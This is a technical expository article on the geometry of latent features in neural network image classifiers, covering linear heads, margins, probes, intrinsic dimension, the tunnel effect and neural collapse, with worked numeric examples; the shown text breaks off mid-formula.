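# Latent features in neural network classifiers and how their geometry relates to correct classification

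## How does a classifier turn channel activations into a class?

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or car. It passes the input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. A training procedure adjusts the layers until the network correctly classifies most of a large set of labelled examples. The numbers computed between the input and the answer are called latent features because they appear in neither. If a layer produces 2,048 of these numbers for every photograph, each photograph is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. We can then ask whether the cats lie close together, how far away the dogs are and in which direction, and whether misclassified photographs lie in unusual places. Feature geometry refers to these distances, angles, spreads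 and dimensions.

How much the geometry matters for a correct answer depends on how the network turns features into a class. Most image classifiers do the complicated computation in earlier layers and end with a weighted sum, which is simple enough that we can write down exactly what makes a prediction correct.

### The parts of an image classifier

Most of the evidence in this field comes from convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image or the previous layer's output and records how strongly the patch at each position matches each filter. Each filter produces a map of numbers called a channel, and each number in the map is an activation. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes a layer's output as a cube whose width and height are those of the image grid, with the channels stacked along its depth. Channels in early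 layers respond to edges and simple textures, while those in later layers respond to larger and more specific things, such as a dog's head.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) follows most convolutions. It replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The resulting activations are never negative, so a channel can be inactive or active to some degree, but it has no opposite state. ReLU also lets the network compute more than a weighted sum of its inputs, because stacked weighted sums with nothing between them are equivalent to a single weighted sum.

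He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the ResNet, a family of convolutional networks that is old by now but that researchers still used as a test subject in 2026. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and begins with 64 channels on a grid of 112 by 112 positions. Deeper in, the grid shrinks and the channels multiply. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels on a grid of only 7 by 7. The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions, which leaves one number per channel, the channel activation. The list of all 2,048 channel activations is the feature vector. (In the smaller ResNet-18 it has 512 entries.)

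The averaging goes back to *Network In Network* (2013), where the last convolutional layer had one channel per class and the averages served as class scores. ResNets also average each channel but allow any number of channels, so they need another layer to turn the averages into class scores. Averaging discards position, so an activation of 49 in one cell of the grid counts as much as an activation of 1 in all 49 cells. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues tried other ways to reduce a channel to one number for their visualisation tool, including its maximum and the sum of its values above a threshold. Those may be better for looking at a channel, but a ResNet's final layer receives only the average.

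*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) tested how much ResNet-50's predictions depend on these averages. The experiment took 2,488 pairs of images from different classes and exchanged only the channel averages between the two images of a pair, at one depth of the network at a time. When the exchange was made just before the pooling step, the prediction matched the class of the image that supplied the averages 93% of the time. This result was predictable, because an exchange at that point gives the final layer the other image's complete feature vector, and the network classified about 93% of unaltered images correctly. A less predictable result was that the same exchange had no effect before the last few blocks of layers. ResNet-50 holds the class in the spatial arrangement of its activations until those last blocks, where the class moves into the averages.

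### Training sets, test sets and other inputs

Researchers train a classifier on one set of labelled images and measure its accuracy on a test set it has never seen. Two common collections are CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. The most widely used part of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Kaiming He and colleagues had to get their results on those test images from a server, and most experiments use the validation images as the test set instead. ResNet-50 misclassified 22.85% of the ImageNet validation images, while a 110-layer ResNet misclassified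 6.43% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

A test set contains the same kind of images as the training set, but two other kinds of input also matter for studying errors. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind the classifier was not trained on, such as a photograph of a violin given to a network trained only on animal images. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the classifier misclassify it.

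### From feature vector to class

The final layer is the linear head. It computes one score per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the feature vector plus a constant. Write $h_k$ for the activation of channel $k$, $w_{ck}$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ for the constant of class $c$. The logit is then

$$z_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,h_k + b_c .$$

The head of ResNet-50 on ImageNet has 2,048 × 1,000 weights and 1,000 constants. All of them stay fixed after training, so the only thing that differs from one image to the next is $h$. (If one applies the same weights at each position before averaging, one gets a heat map of where in the image the evidence for a class lies, which is how Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, made this sum popular as a tool.)

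A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. This is always the class with the highest logit, because the exponential in softmax preserves order, so softmax doesn't affect which class is predicted. The probabilities also always sum to 100%, so a network whose classes are all animals will divide the full 100% among them and predict an animal even when given a picture of a violin.

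Now let $y$ be the true class. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class:

$$m = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j .$$

The prediction is correct if and only if the margin is positive (at exactly zero, two classes tie). Accuracy is therefore the share of test inputs with a positive margin, and a property of the features can explain correct classification only by affecting the margin.

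Since logits are sums over channels, the margin is one too. If $r$ is the strongest rival class, then

$$m = \sum_k (w_{yk} - w_{rk})\,h_k + (b_y - b_r) .$$

Each term of the sum is one channel's contribution to the margin. The term is positive if the channel's activation favors the true class and negative if it favors the other class. Its size depends on both the activation and the difference between the channel's two weights. A channel that responds to fur may be very active for a cat but contribute little to separating cats from dogs, because its weights for the two classes are similar.

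A channel's relevance to a class is different from its contribution to that class's logit. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, define relevance as the gradient of the logit with respect to the channel's activation, which is the rate at which the logit rises with the activation. For a linear head, this gradient is the learned weight $w_{ck}$, as Shu (2026) also notes in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*. The contribution is the weight times the activation, $w_{ck}h_k$, so a channel with zero activation contributes nothing even if it is highly relevant.

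Yan and colleagues sort channels into positively and negatively relevant ones by the sign of the weight. The sign alone has limited meaning, because only differences between the weights of different classes affect the outcome. Adding 1 to a channel's weight for every class raises all the logits by the same amount and changes neither the prediction nor any probability. In practice, weight decay, a penalty on large weights that He and colleagues and most others use in training, favours the version in which a channel's weights average to zero over the classes. A positive weight then roughly means "more than for the average class", but it does not show how the channel affects the choice between that class and its closest competitor.

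Shu gives a visual impression of how the two groups work together. The method renders what each channel of the last layer holds as a picture and then adds up these pictures with the weights of the predicted class, once for the channels with positive weights, once for those with negative weights, and once for all of them. On photographs of birds and pets, in four networks, the positive part and the negative part each showed object and background in about the same proportion. The full sum concentrated on the object. If that is right, then looking only at the channels that favour a class gives a poor idea of what the class score responds to, because much of the background drops out only when the channels that count against the class come in. (The pictures do depend on an additional trained correction, so they are a rendering of the channels and should not be taken for the channels themselves.)

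### A small example

Suppose a network has three classes and four channels, with all constants set to zero. The channels respond to fur, snouts, wheels and shiny surfaces. Real channels are rarely so easy to name, but the arithmetic is the same. A photograph of a cat produces the feature vector (4, 1, 0, 2).

| Channel | Activation | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Weight for car | Contribution to cat's lead over dog |
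|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | +2 |
| Snout | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wheels | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shine | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| **Logit, or sum** | | **5** | **3** | **−2** | **+2** |

The logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −2 for car. The classifier predicts cat, with a margin of 2 over dog and a probability of about 0.88.

The fur channel adds 4 to the cat logit and 2 to the dog logit, so it increases cat's lead over dog by only 2. Whether a channel favors cat depends on the competing class, since the shine channel increases cat's lead over dog by 1 but reduces its lead over car by 1.

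The correct answer "cat" also depends on the wheel channel being inactive, which is easy to miss if one lists only the active channels. If a parked car behind the cat raises the wheel activation from 0, the cat logit falls. At an activation of 2, the cat and dog logits are tied at 3. Above 2, the network predicts "dog" until the car logit catches up at an activation of 5, even though the weight between the wheel channel and the dog class is zero.

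Doubling all four activations to (8, 2, 0, 4) doubles the logits to 10, 6 and −4. The predicted class is still cat, and its probability rises from 0.88 to about 0.98.

Swapping the activations of fur and snout, instead of doubling, gives (1, 4, 0, 2). The total is still 7, the vector's length is still √21, or about 4.6, and the same three channels are active. But the logits are 2, 4.5 and 1, and the network predicts "dog" with a probability of about 0.90.

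The pattern of activation strengths across the channels, together with the classifier's weights, determines the class. Neither a list of active channels nor the total amount of activity is enough to determine it. The overall size of the activations mainly affects the network's confidence.

### Direction and length

The doubling step is an example of temperature scaling, a well-known technique that multiplies all logits by the same positive number to make a classifier more or less certain without changing the order of the classes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) study this technique in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. As the multiplier goes to zero, the probabilities approach an even spread over the classes, and as it grows without limit, they approach certainty for the top class. They also prove that, among all ways of replacing the logits with weighted sums of themselves plus constants, temperature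 scaling is the only one that never changes a prediction. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) makes the same point one step earlier in the network, where multiplying the feature vector by a number has the same effect as dividing the softmax temperature by it. This is strictly true only if the constants added when computing the logits from the features are zero.

Geometrically, a weighted sum of channel activations is a dot product. Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, therefore write the logit as

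$$z_c = \lVert w_c \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_c + b_c ,$$

that is, the length of the class's weight vector, times the length of the feature vector, times the cosine of the angle between them, plus the constant. The length of $h$ is the same factor for every class, so it cannot affect the ranking when the constants are zero. The lengths of the weight vectors can, in principle, but training tends to make them similar across classes. That leaves the angles. In the example, the feature vector (4, 1, 0, 2) makes an angle of about 43° with the cat weights, 54° with the dog weights and 105° with the car weights. After the swap it makes 73° with cat, 29° with dog and 83° with car.

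"A linear classifier reads a direction in feature space, not a length", as Yıldırım puts it. This can sound as if activation strengths didn't matter, and another result from the same experiments shows why that would be a misreading. When Yıldırım replaced the strengths of each image's activations with the average strengths over a batch of images, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell to near chance. It had to. After ReLU no activation has a minus sign, so the strengths are all there is, and the replacement makes every image look the same to the layers that follow. The length of the vector is a single number for all channels together. The strengths of the channels relative to one another are the direction. (The raw size of one channel taken by itself is partly a matter of convention, since one can multiply the channel by ten, divide its weights by ten, and leave every logit as it was.)

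Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them, differ in that their final features can be negative as well as positive. The logit formula is the same, but a negative activation raises the logit of any class with a negative weight on that channel. Yıldırım replaced the activation strengths in ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, with batch averages, and accuracy stayed above 90%. This was because the activations kept their signs, which largely determined the direction of the feature vector.

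The length of the feature vector does not decide the class, but training still tends to increase it. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, and this loss keeps falling after the predicted class is already correct. In the example, doubling the vector's length cuts the loss from about 0.13 to about 0.02 without making any more answers correct. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) derives from this that training increases the length of the feature vector and reduces its angle to the true class's weights, so long vectors and confident predictions tend to go together. A proposition in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) states that, whatever the weights are, uncertainty measured from the top softmax probability rises as the feature vector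 gets shorter.

Higher confidence does not make a prediction correct. If the image with the swapped activations had really been a cat, doubling its features would have lowered the probability of cat from 7% to below 1%. Confidence also depends on the feature vector's direction, so length determines it only for a given direction. Park and colleagues plotted the confidence of ResNet-50 on ImageNet against both and found that it drops when the vector gets shorter and when it points further away from the centre of its class (the point where the loss for that class is lowest).

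### Flat-sided regions, and what the constants do

The boundary between two classes $c$ and $j$ is the set of feature vectors for which their logits are equal, $(w_c - w_j)\cdot h + b_c - b_j = 0$. This set is a flat surface, called a plane in three dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The region where class $c$ wins lies on its side of the boundary with every other class, so the region has flat sides and is convex. If two feature vectors are both classified as "cat", so is every point on the straight line between them. The earlier layers therefore have to map all cat photographs into one such region, however complicated the set of photographs is, or the head will misclassify some of them.

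Dividing the margin by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors gives the distance to the boundary. For the cat photograph, this distance is 2 divided by about 1.58, or roughly 1.3, while the activation vector has length 4.6. The nearest point on the boundary is (3.6, 1.8, 0.8, 1.6), where the cat and dog scores are both 3.6. Moving there changes each channel by less than 1. A small change spread over all channels in the right proportions can therefore eliminate a margin that looked large.

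With zero constants, every boundary runs through the origin, where all activations are zero, and the regions are cones that start there. Scaling a feature vector by a positive factor therefore never changes its class. This no longer holds with non-zero constants. If the dog class in the example has a constant of 1.5, the original vector yields logits of 5 for cat and 4.5 for dog, so the classifier still chooses cat, but by a smaller margin. Halving the vector gives 2.5 for cat and 3 for dog, which changes the class to dog. The switch happens at three quarters of the original length, and as the vector approaches zero, the classifier always ends up choosing the class with the largest constant. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* treats the constant as the weight on an additional feature that always equals 1. Scaling the real channels while this feature stays at 1 changes the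 direction of the extended vector, which is why the class can change.

Park and colleagues tested how much this matters in real networks. They took feature vectors of correctly classified images, moved each in a straight line to the origin in 100 equal steps, and noted the step at which the prediction first went wrong. If the class regions are cones, this should happen only at the very end. In ResNet-50, the average was step 99.9 on CIFAR-10, 99.4 on CIFAR-100 and 99.8 on ImageNet. MobileNetV2 (a small convolutional network) and Swin-T (a transformer) had averages between 98.5 and 99.9. DeiT-T, a small transformer, had the lowest average, 90.0 on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 9.0. On average, its features shrank to about a tenth of their original length before the prediction went wrong.

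Park and colleagues attribute this to the constants, most of which end up close to zero after training. To draw the regions, they built versions of ResNet-50 with only two feature dimensions, and they started some of them with constants as low as −12.0 and as high as 15.7. Training still produced cones around the origin, although they show another two-dimensional network in which the cones were imperfect. Years earlier, Zhou and colleagues had set the constants to zero and reported little to no effect on classification.

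Averages can hide what happens to borderline images, the ones whose correct classification is in doubt. If the constants differ even slightly between classes, a small change in the length of the feature vector can change the predicted class of an image with a tiny margin. For most images, the natural variation in length is far too small to matter. The length of ResNet-50's feature vectors on ImageNet had a standard deviation of about 15% of its mean, much less than the shrinkage at which predictions changed in the test.

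### Why earlier layers are different

This description is exact only for the last layer. An earlier channel's activation passes through more convolutions and ReLU steps before it reaches the logits, so its effect on them is not a fixed weight times the activation.

Ignoring the averaging over positions, suppose the wheel channel in the example subtracts 3 from the value of an earlier channel $u$ and applies ReLU. For the cat photograph, $u$ is 2, so the wheel channel outputs ReLU(−1) = 0. A slightly higher $u$ would still give 0, so the gradient of the cat logit with respect to $u$ is zero, and $u$ has no relevance by the definition above. But the gradient only describes the effect of small changes. If $u$ rises to 6, the wheel activation becomes 3, the cat logit falls to 2, and the network classifies the photograph as "dog".

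In a network whose only non-linearities are ReLU-type functions, the gradient gives the exact effect of a change in activations as long as the change doesn't switch any later unit on or off. Often only small changes meet this condition. The first convolutional layer of ResNet-50 alone has about 800,000 activations, and a change there passes through dozens of layers, each with some units close to zero.

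Yan and colleagues needed relevances at earlier layers for a method that adjusts channels during training. They defined a channel's relevance as the gradient of the sum of the few highest logits with respect to a small amount added equally to every position of the channel. Computing this gradient through the real network while training it would have required second derivatives, which can make training unstable, so they attached a small auxiliary classifier to the layer and used its gradients instead. The resulting relevance is an estimate, because it is valid only for small changes and comes from the auxiliary classifier rather than the rest of the network. It is also specific to one image, because the gradient at an earlier channel depends on which later units are active. The same channel can count for "cat" in one image and against it in another, whereas the head's weights are the same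 for every image.

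## How does class information build up from layer to layer?

The linear head can classify images correctly only if each class falls in its own flat-sided region, but the raw pixels of photographs aren't arranged this way. Two pictures of the same cat, one in sunlight and one indoors, can differ more in their pixels than pictures of a cat and a dog on the same sofa. Studies of how the layers separate the classes seem to conflict. Some report steady progress from the first layer on, while others report almost none until close to the last. Differences in what the studies measured and how hard their images were to classify explain most of the conflict.

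### Linear probes

The linear probe is the oldest of these tools and still the most common. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* as a small classifier attached to each layer of a trained network. To train a probe, researchers freeze the network's weights, run labelled images through the network and record the activations $h$ at the chosen layer. They then train a linear classifier, $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, to predict the class from those activations alone, and test it on held-out images. Training the probe never changes the network, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers.

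Early layers have so many activations that a probe could memorise its training images. For ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio therefore averaged each channel over all positions before probing, as the network does before its head. On ImageNet, where guessing is right 0.1% of the time, a probe on the input classified 1% of the validation images correctly. Accuracy was 6% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 24% after the seventh, 49% after the thirteenth and 69% after the last. It rose at every block but one.

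This rise occurs because the layers make class information already in the image easier to extract with a weighted sum, and a probe measures how easy that is. The layers can't add new information about the class, because each one computes only from its input.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses what the probe found. Alain and Bengio also probed a small convolutional network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, before training it. Its random layers already cut the probe error from 8% to 2%. In ResNet-50, the probe after the seventh block classified 24% of the images correctly from channel averages alone, yet in Yıldırım's exchange experiment the averages at that depth had no effect on the prediction. (The two experiments may have used different trained copies of ResNet-50.) The averages in the middle of ResNet-50 carry some class information, but the prediction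 hardly seems to depend on it.

A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the class may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up, or in the spatial arrangement that the averaging discarded. The probe may also make poor use of the information it receives. Alain and Bengio's last probe received nearly the same numbers as ResNet-50's own head but misclassified 31% of the images, while He and colleagues reported 22.85% for the whole network. Differences in testing may explain part of that gap. Probes also don't explain why a deep nonlinear network should make its classes linearly readable, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls results of this kind "largely descriptive" for that reason.

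### When images of one class become neighbours

A probe can reweight the channels, so a stricter test is whether images of one class lie close together without any reweighting. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), passed 90,000 ImageNet training images, 300 from each of 300 classes, through the 152-layer ResNet. At each layer they found the 30 nearest neighbours of every image and calculated what fraction belonged to the same class as the image. This fraction was only 0.10 at layer 142 but reached 0.72 by the end of the network. The change happened earlier for some images than for others. At layer 151, some had almost only neighbours of their own class, while others had almost none.

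Doimo and colleagues also looked for groups of images without using the labels. They estimated the density of images around each one and searched for density peaks, which are images with a higher density than all their neighbours. They assigned every other image to a peak by stepping repeatedly to the nearest image with a higher density until they reached one. They merged two peaks if the dip in density between them was too shallow to be statistically reliable.

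The input had two large peaks, roughly the light images and the dark ones. By layer 34 these had merged into a single peak. Two large peaks appeared again at layer 97, one containing mostly animals and the other mostly artefacts. They lasted until layer 142, where they still contained 97% of the images. Within about ten layers, they then broke up into groups such as insects, birds, ships and buildings, and finally into single classes. Ten other networks, from the ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and GoogLeNet families, also showed a late jump in same-class neighbours.

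Probe accuracy rises gradually through ResNet-50, while neighbourhoods in a closely related network stay mixed for more than 90% of the depth. These results can both be right because the distance between two images adds up their differences along all directions, and in the middle layers most of those differences have little to do with class. A probe can use just the few directions along which the classes differ. The late jump therefore marks the point where class becomes the main difference between activation vectors. Doimo and colleagues add that ImageNet's nested categories matter here, and that the change is much smoother on simpler datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

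### Spread within classes and between them

One can express the same idea as a ratio. Let $V_W$ be the average squared distance of an image from its class mean at some layer, and $V_B$ the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. The two add up to the total variance, so

$$\frac{V_W}{V_W + V_B}$$

is the share of the variance that lies within classes. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, followed this share through fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other small collections. They call a layer collapsed when the share is below about 0.2. In each network that showed neural collapse at the end (the state that *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) first described for the last layer),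 they found a layer from which all later ones were collapsed too. From there on, assigning each image to the nearest class mean was as accurate as the network itself.

The collapsed layers needed little training. Rangamani and colleagues built ten-layer fully connected networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and gave layers 7 to 10 fixed, symmetric weights from the start. Training only the layers below them did not reduce accuracy, but accuracy fell when more layers were fixed, from layer 6 downwards.

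In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) studied a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet-18. The spread within classes fell mainly in the shallow layers, near the input, and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept growing to the last layer. The exception was CIFAR-100, where the spread within classes did not clearly fall.

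Early layers can nearly classify easy images on their own. For MNIST and for SVHN, a collection of house numbers, Parker and colleagues found that choosing the class with the nearest mean in a shallow layer already gave the same answer as the complete network. For CIFAR-100, this was true only in the final layers. However, the measurements used training images, which the networks had learned to classify without error, and an early layer may group those better than new ones.

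The effect of depth depends on the task. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compared networks with different numbers of hidden layers on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. In networks deeper than some threshold, nearest-mean classification was close to perfect in all of the top layers.

During training, deeper layers may collapse before shallower ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that in a network with three hidden layers, the last one collapsed first and furthest, while the one before it collapsed later and less. This was a single preliminary run on 1,000 digits, and it did not show whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse as far.

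### How many dimensions do the images occupy?

A layer's activation vectors for a set of images may occupy only a small part of the layer's activation space. Their intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within that part. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it.

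Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method named TwoNN, which needs only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Let $\mu_i$ be the second distance divided by the first for point $i$. The number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$ on a $d$-dimensional surface, and it follows that the chance of a ratio above $t$ is $t^{-d}$. On a line, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions only about one in a thousand does. The value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely is

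$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of points. If the logarithms average 0.05, the estimate is 20; if they average 0.01, it is 100. The method assumes that the density of points hardly changes between a point and its second neighbour, and it gives values that are too low when the true dimension is above about 20.

Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of layer activations in 14 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-152, using 500 images from each of seven classes. The dimension first rose and then fell from layer to layer, a profile they call a hunchback. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer, measured on about 2,000 images from all classes, it was between 12 and 25, although that layer has 512 to 4,096 units. Networks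 with a lower dimension in that layer made fewer errors on test images (correlation 0.94).

Two controls link the fall in the later layers to learning. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the estimate stayed flat across layers. In a small network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the estimate rose over the second half of the layers.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension rise in the early layers, but Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true intrinsic dimension never increases from one layer to the next. Almost every standard layer has a limit on how much it can stretch the distance between two points. A map with such a limit can fold or flatten a sheet, but it can't turn the sheet into a solid block. The rising estimates must therefore reflect something other than the true dimension.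 The proof also holds when each class lies on its own separate surface.

Ansuini and colleagues had already found a likely mechanism. They added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST digit, the same for all its pixels, which stretched the data along one direction. The estimated dimension of the input dropped from about 13 to about 3, and a network trained on these images showed a hunchback that was absent in the network trained on the original images. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains the effect with a simple case, in which multiplying one coordinate by a large factor makes a finite sample of points look one-dimensional. When the first layers shrink the stretched direction, the estimate rises because the other dimensions become visible again, while the true dimension stays the same or falls.

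Schulte and Rügamer propose that the hunchback mainly tracks how evenly the variance is spread across directions. A measure of that spread, the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, rose and fell along with the estimated dimension in convolutional networks, vision transformers and three language models. Their proposal fits the brightness experiment, but it fits less well with another result from Ansuini and colleagues, who counted the directions needed to cover 90% of the variance in VGG-16 and got much the same profile with trained and with random weights. The two studies measured spread differently, so the question is open. Either way, the estimate still falls in the late layers and that fall is still linked to training, but the quantity that falls may not be dimension.

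### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) divide deep classifiers into an extractor, whose layers make the classes linearly separable, and a tunnel, whose later layers compress the resulting representations and add little accuracy. They define the tunnel as starting at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

| Network | Layers | Training images | Tunnel starts at layer |
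|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |

Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel and left the extractor unchanged. Adding classes shortened the tunnel, but adding images per class made little difference. VGG-19 needed seven layers for both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which has the same number of classes but several times as many images.

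Masarczyk and colleagues measured the compression by numerical rank, which is the number of singular values of a layer's activation covariance matrix that are at least a thousandth of the largest. These singular values are the variances along the activations' main directions. In the tunnel of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. The rank of the deeper layers dropped to that level within the first 75 training steps. ResNet-34 kept a higher rank, with a spike at layer 29.

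Directions that don't help to separate the ten training classes may still help to classify other images. Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on the layers of CIFAR-10 networks to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then declined along with the rank.

Tunnel layers still affect accuracy. Their weights changed little in training, but when Masarczyk and colleagues reset them to their initial values, accuracy fell sharply. Rangamani and colleagues, by contrast, used fixed layers without losing accuracy. This is probably because their lower layers trained with the fixed layers already in place and could adapt to them, whereas Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel layers after training.

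Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, doubted that results from 32-by-32-pixel images would hold elsewhere. They trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) and fitted 8,604 probes. To measure the tunnel, they took probe accuracy on unfamiliar datasets at the penultimate layer as a percentage of the accuracy at the best layer. Averaged over those datasets, the percentage was below 80% for 39 networks, which they count as a strong tunnel, and at least 95% for 4, which they count as no tunnel.

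The training conditions accounted for much of the difference. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the retained accuracy from 64% to 78%. Going from 11 to 17 layers in a VGG-style network lowered it from 89% to 69%. More classes helped a good deal, even with the total number of images held at 10,000. The choice between a convolutional network and a transformer mattered least of the eight variables. Harun and colleagues then probed eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet and found no tunnel in most of them and a weak one in the two versions of ResNet-50. They conclude that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training images and can take up the whole network. This agrees with Doimo and colleagues' finding that the classes in ResNet-152 came together only in the last ten layers or so, which left little room for a tunnel.

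The same study gives reason to doubt the 95% rule. In a 17-layer network trained on small images, probes for the training classes reached the 95% mark at layer 14, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets had been falling since layer 9. Harun and colleagues also dispute a claim about learning two tasks in turn. Masarczyk and colleagues had trained a network on one half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other, and could swap the tunnels from the two stages without losing accuracy. When Harun and colleagues repeated this with ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, accuracy on the first task fell from 64% to 38% after they combined the first-stage extractor with the second-stage tunnel. With larger images, it fell from 74% to 54%. This suggests that, at least on harder images, the late layers learn things specific to their task.

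### The best layer for unfamiliar images

More recent work has mostly studied which layer to use when the test images differ from the training images. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) includes tests on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs land birds and water birds with matching or mismatched backgrounds. The lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background was 79.4% for a probe on the penultimate layer and 86.7% for a probe on the layer before it, when neither had trained on examples of the changed conditions. With a few such examples, the figures rose to 93.9% and 94.0%. The penultimate layer evidently still held the information needed to classify the birds, but the probe trained without those examples had not learned the right directions.

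In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) conclude that deeper layers of vision transformers do worse mainly because the new images differ from the pretraining images. Deeper layers can also do worse on familiar classes. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) split a VGG-19 and a vision transformer into five parts each and usually got the best CIFAR-10 accuracy after removing the top one or two. That experiment used kernel-based readouts, which can draw curved boundaries, so its results don't compare directly with those of linear probes.

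Probing a transformer involves choosing a position within a block as well as a depth. Each block has an attention module, which passes information between image patches, and a feed-forward module, which processes each patch separately. Odonnat and colleagues found that probing the output of the whole block, the usual choice, did not work best. The activations inside the feed-forward module worked best when the new images differed strongly from the pretraining images, and the normalised output of the attention module worked best when they differed little.

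*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) extends the comparison to language models and recommends one place to probe in each kind of network. For language models, it is a normalisation step at about 60% of the depth. For vision models, it is the feed-forward activations at the very end of the network, and their advantage grew as the new task moved further from the pretraining data. A poor probe result at the output of a vision transformer's last block is therefore weak evidence that the network has discarded the information, since a probe slightly earlier in the same block may still find it.

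## What shape do the classes take after long training?

In the last layers of a trained classifier, the feature vectors of images from one class lie close together. They can move much closer if training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. Researchers call this period, when the training error stays at zero and the loss still shrinks, the terminal phase of training. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho measured the feature vectors during this phase in networks of three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) trained on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. They found that the features kept approaching the same highly symmetric arrangement, which they named neural collapse.

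### The four properties

Suppose there are $K$ classes with $n$ training images each. Let $h_{c,i}$ be the feature vector of image $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the average of all the class means. Two matrices describe the spread within classes and between them:

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{c,i}(h_{c,i}-\mu_c)(h_{c,i}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

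In a collapsed network, every feature vector sits at its class mean, so $\Sigma_W$ is zero. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, gives the usual measure of how close a network has come:

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

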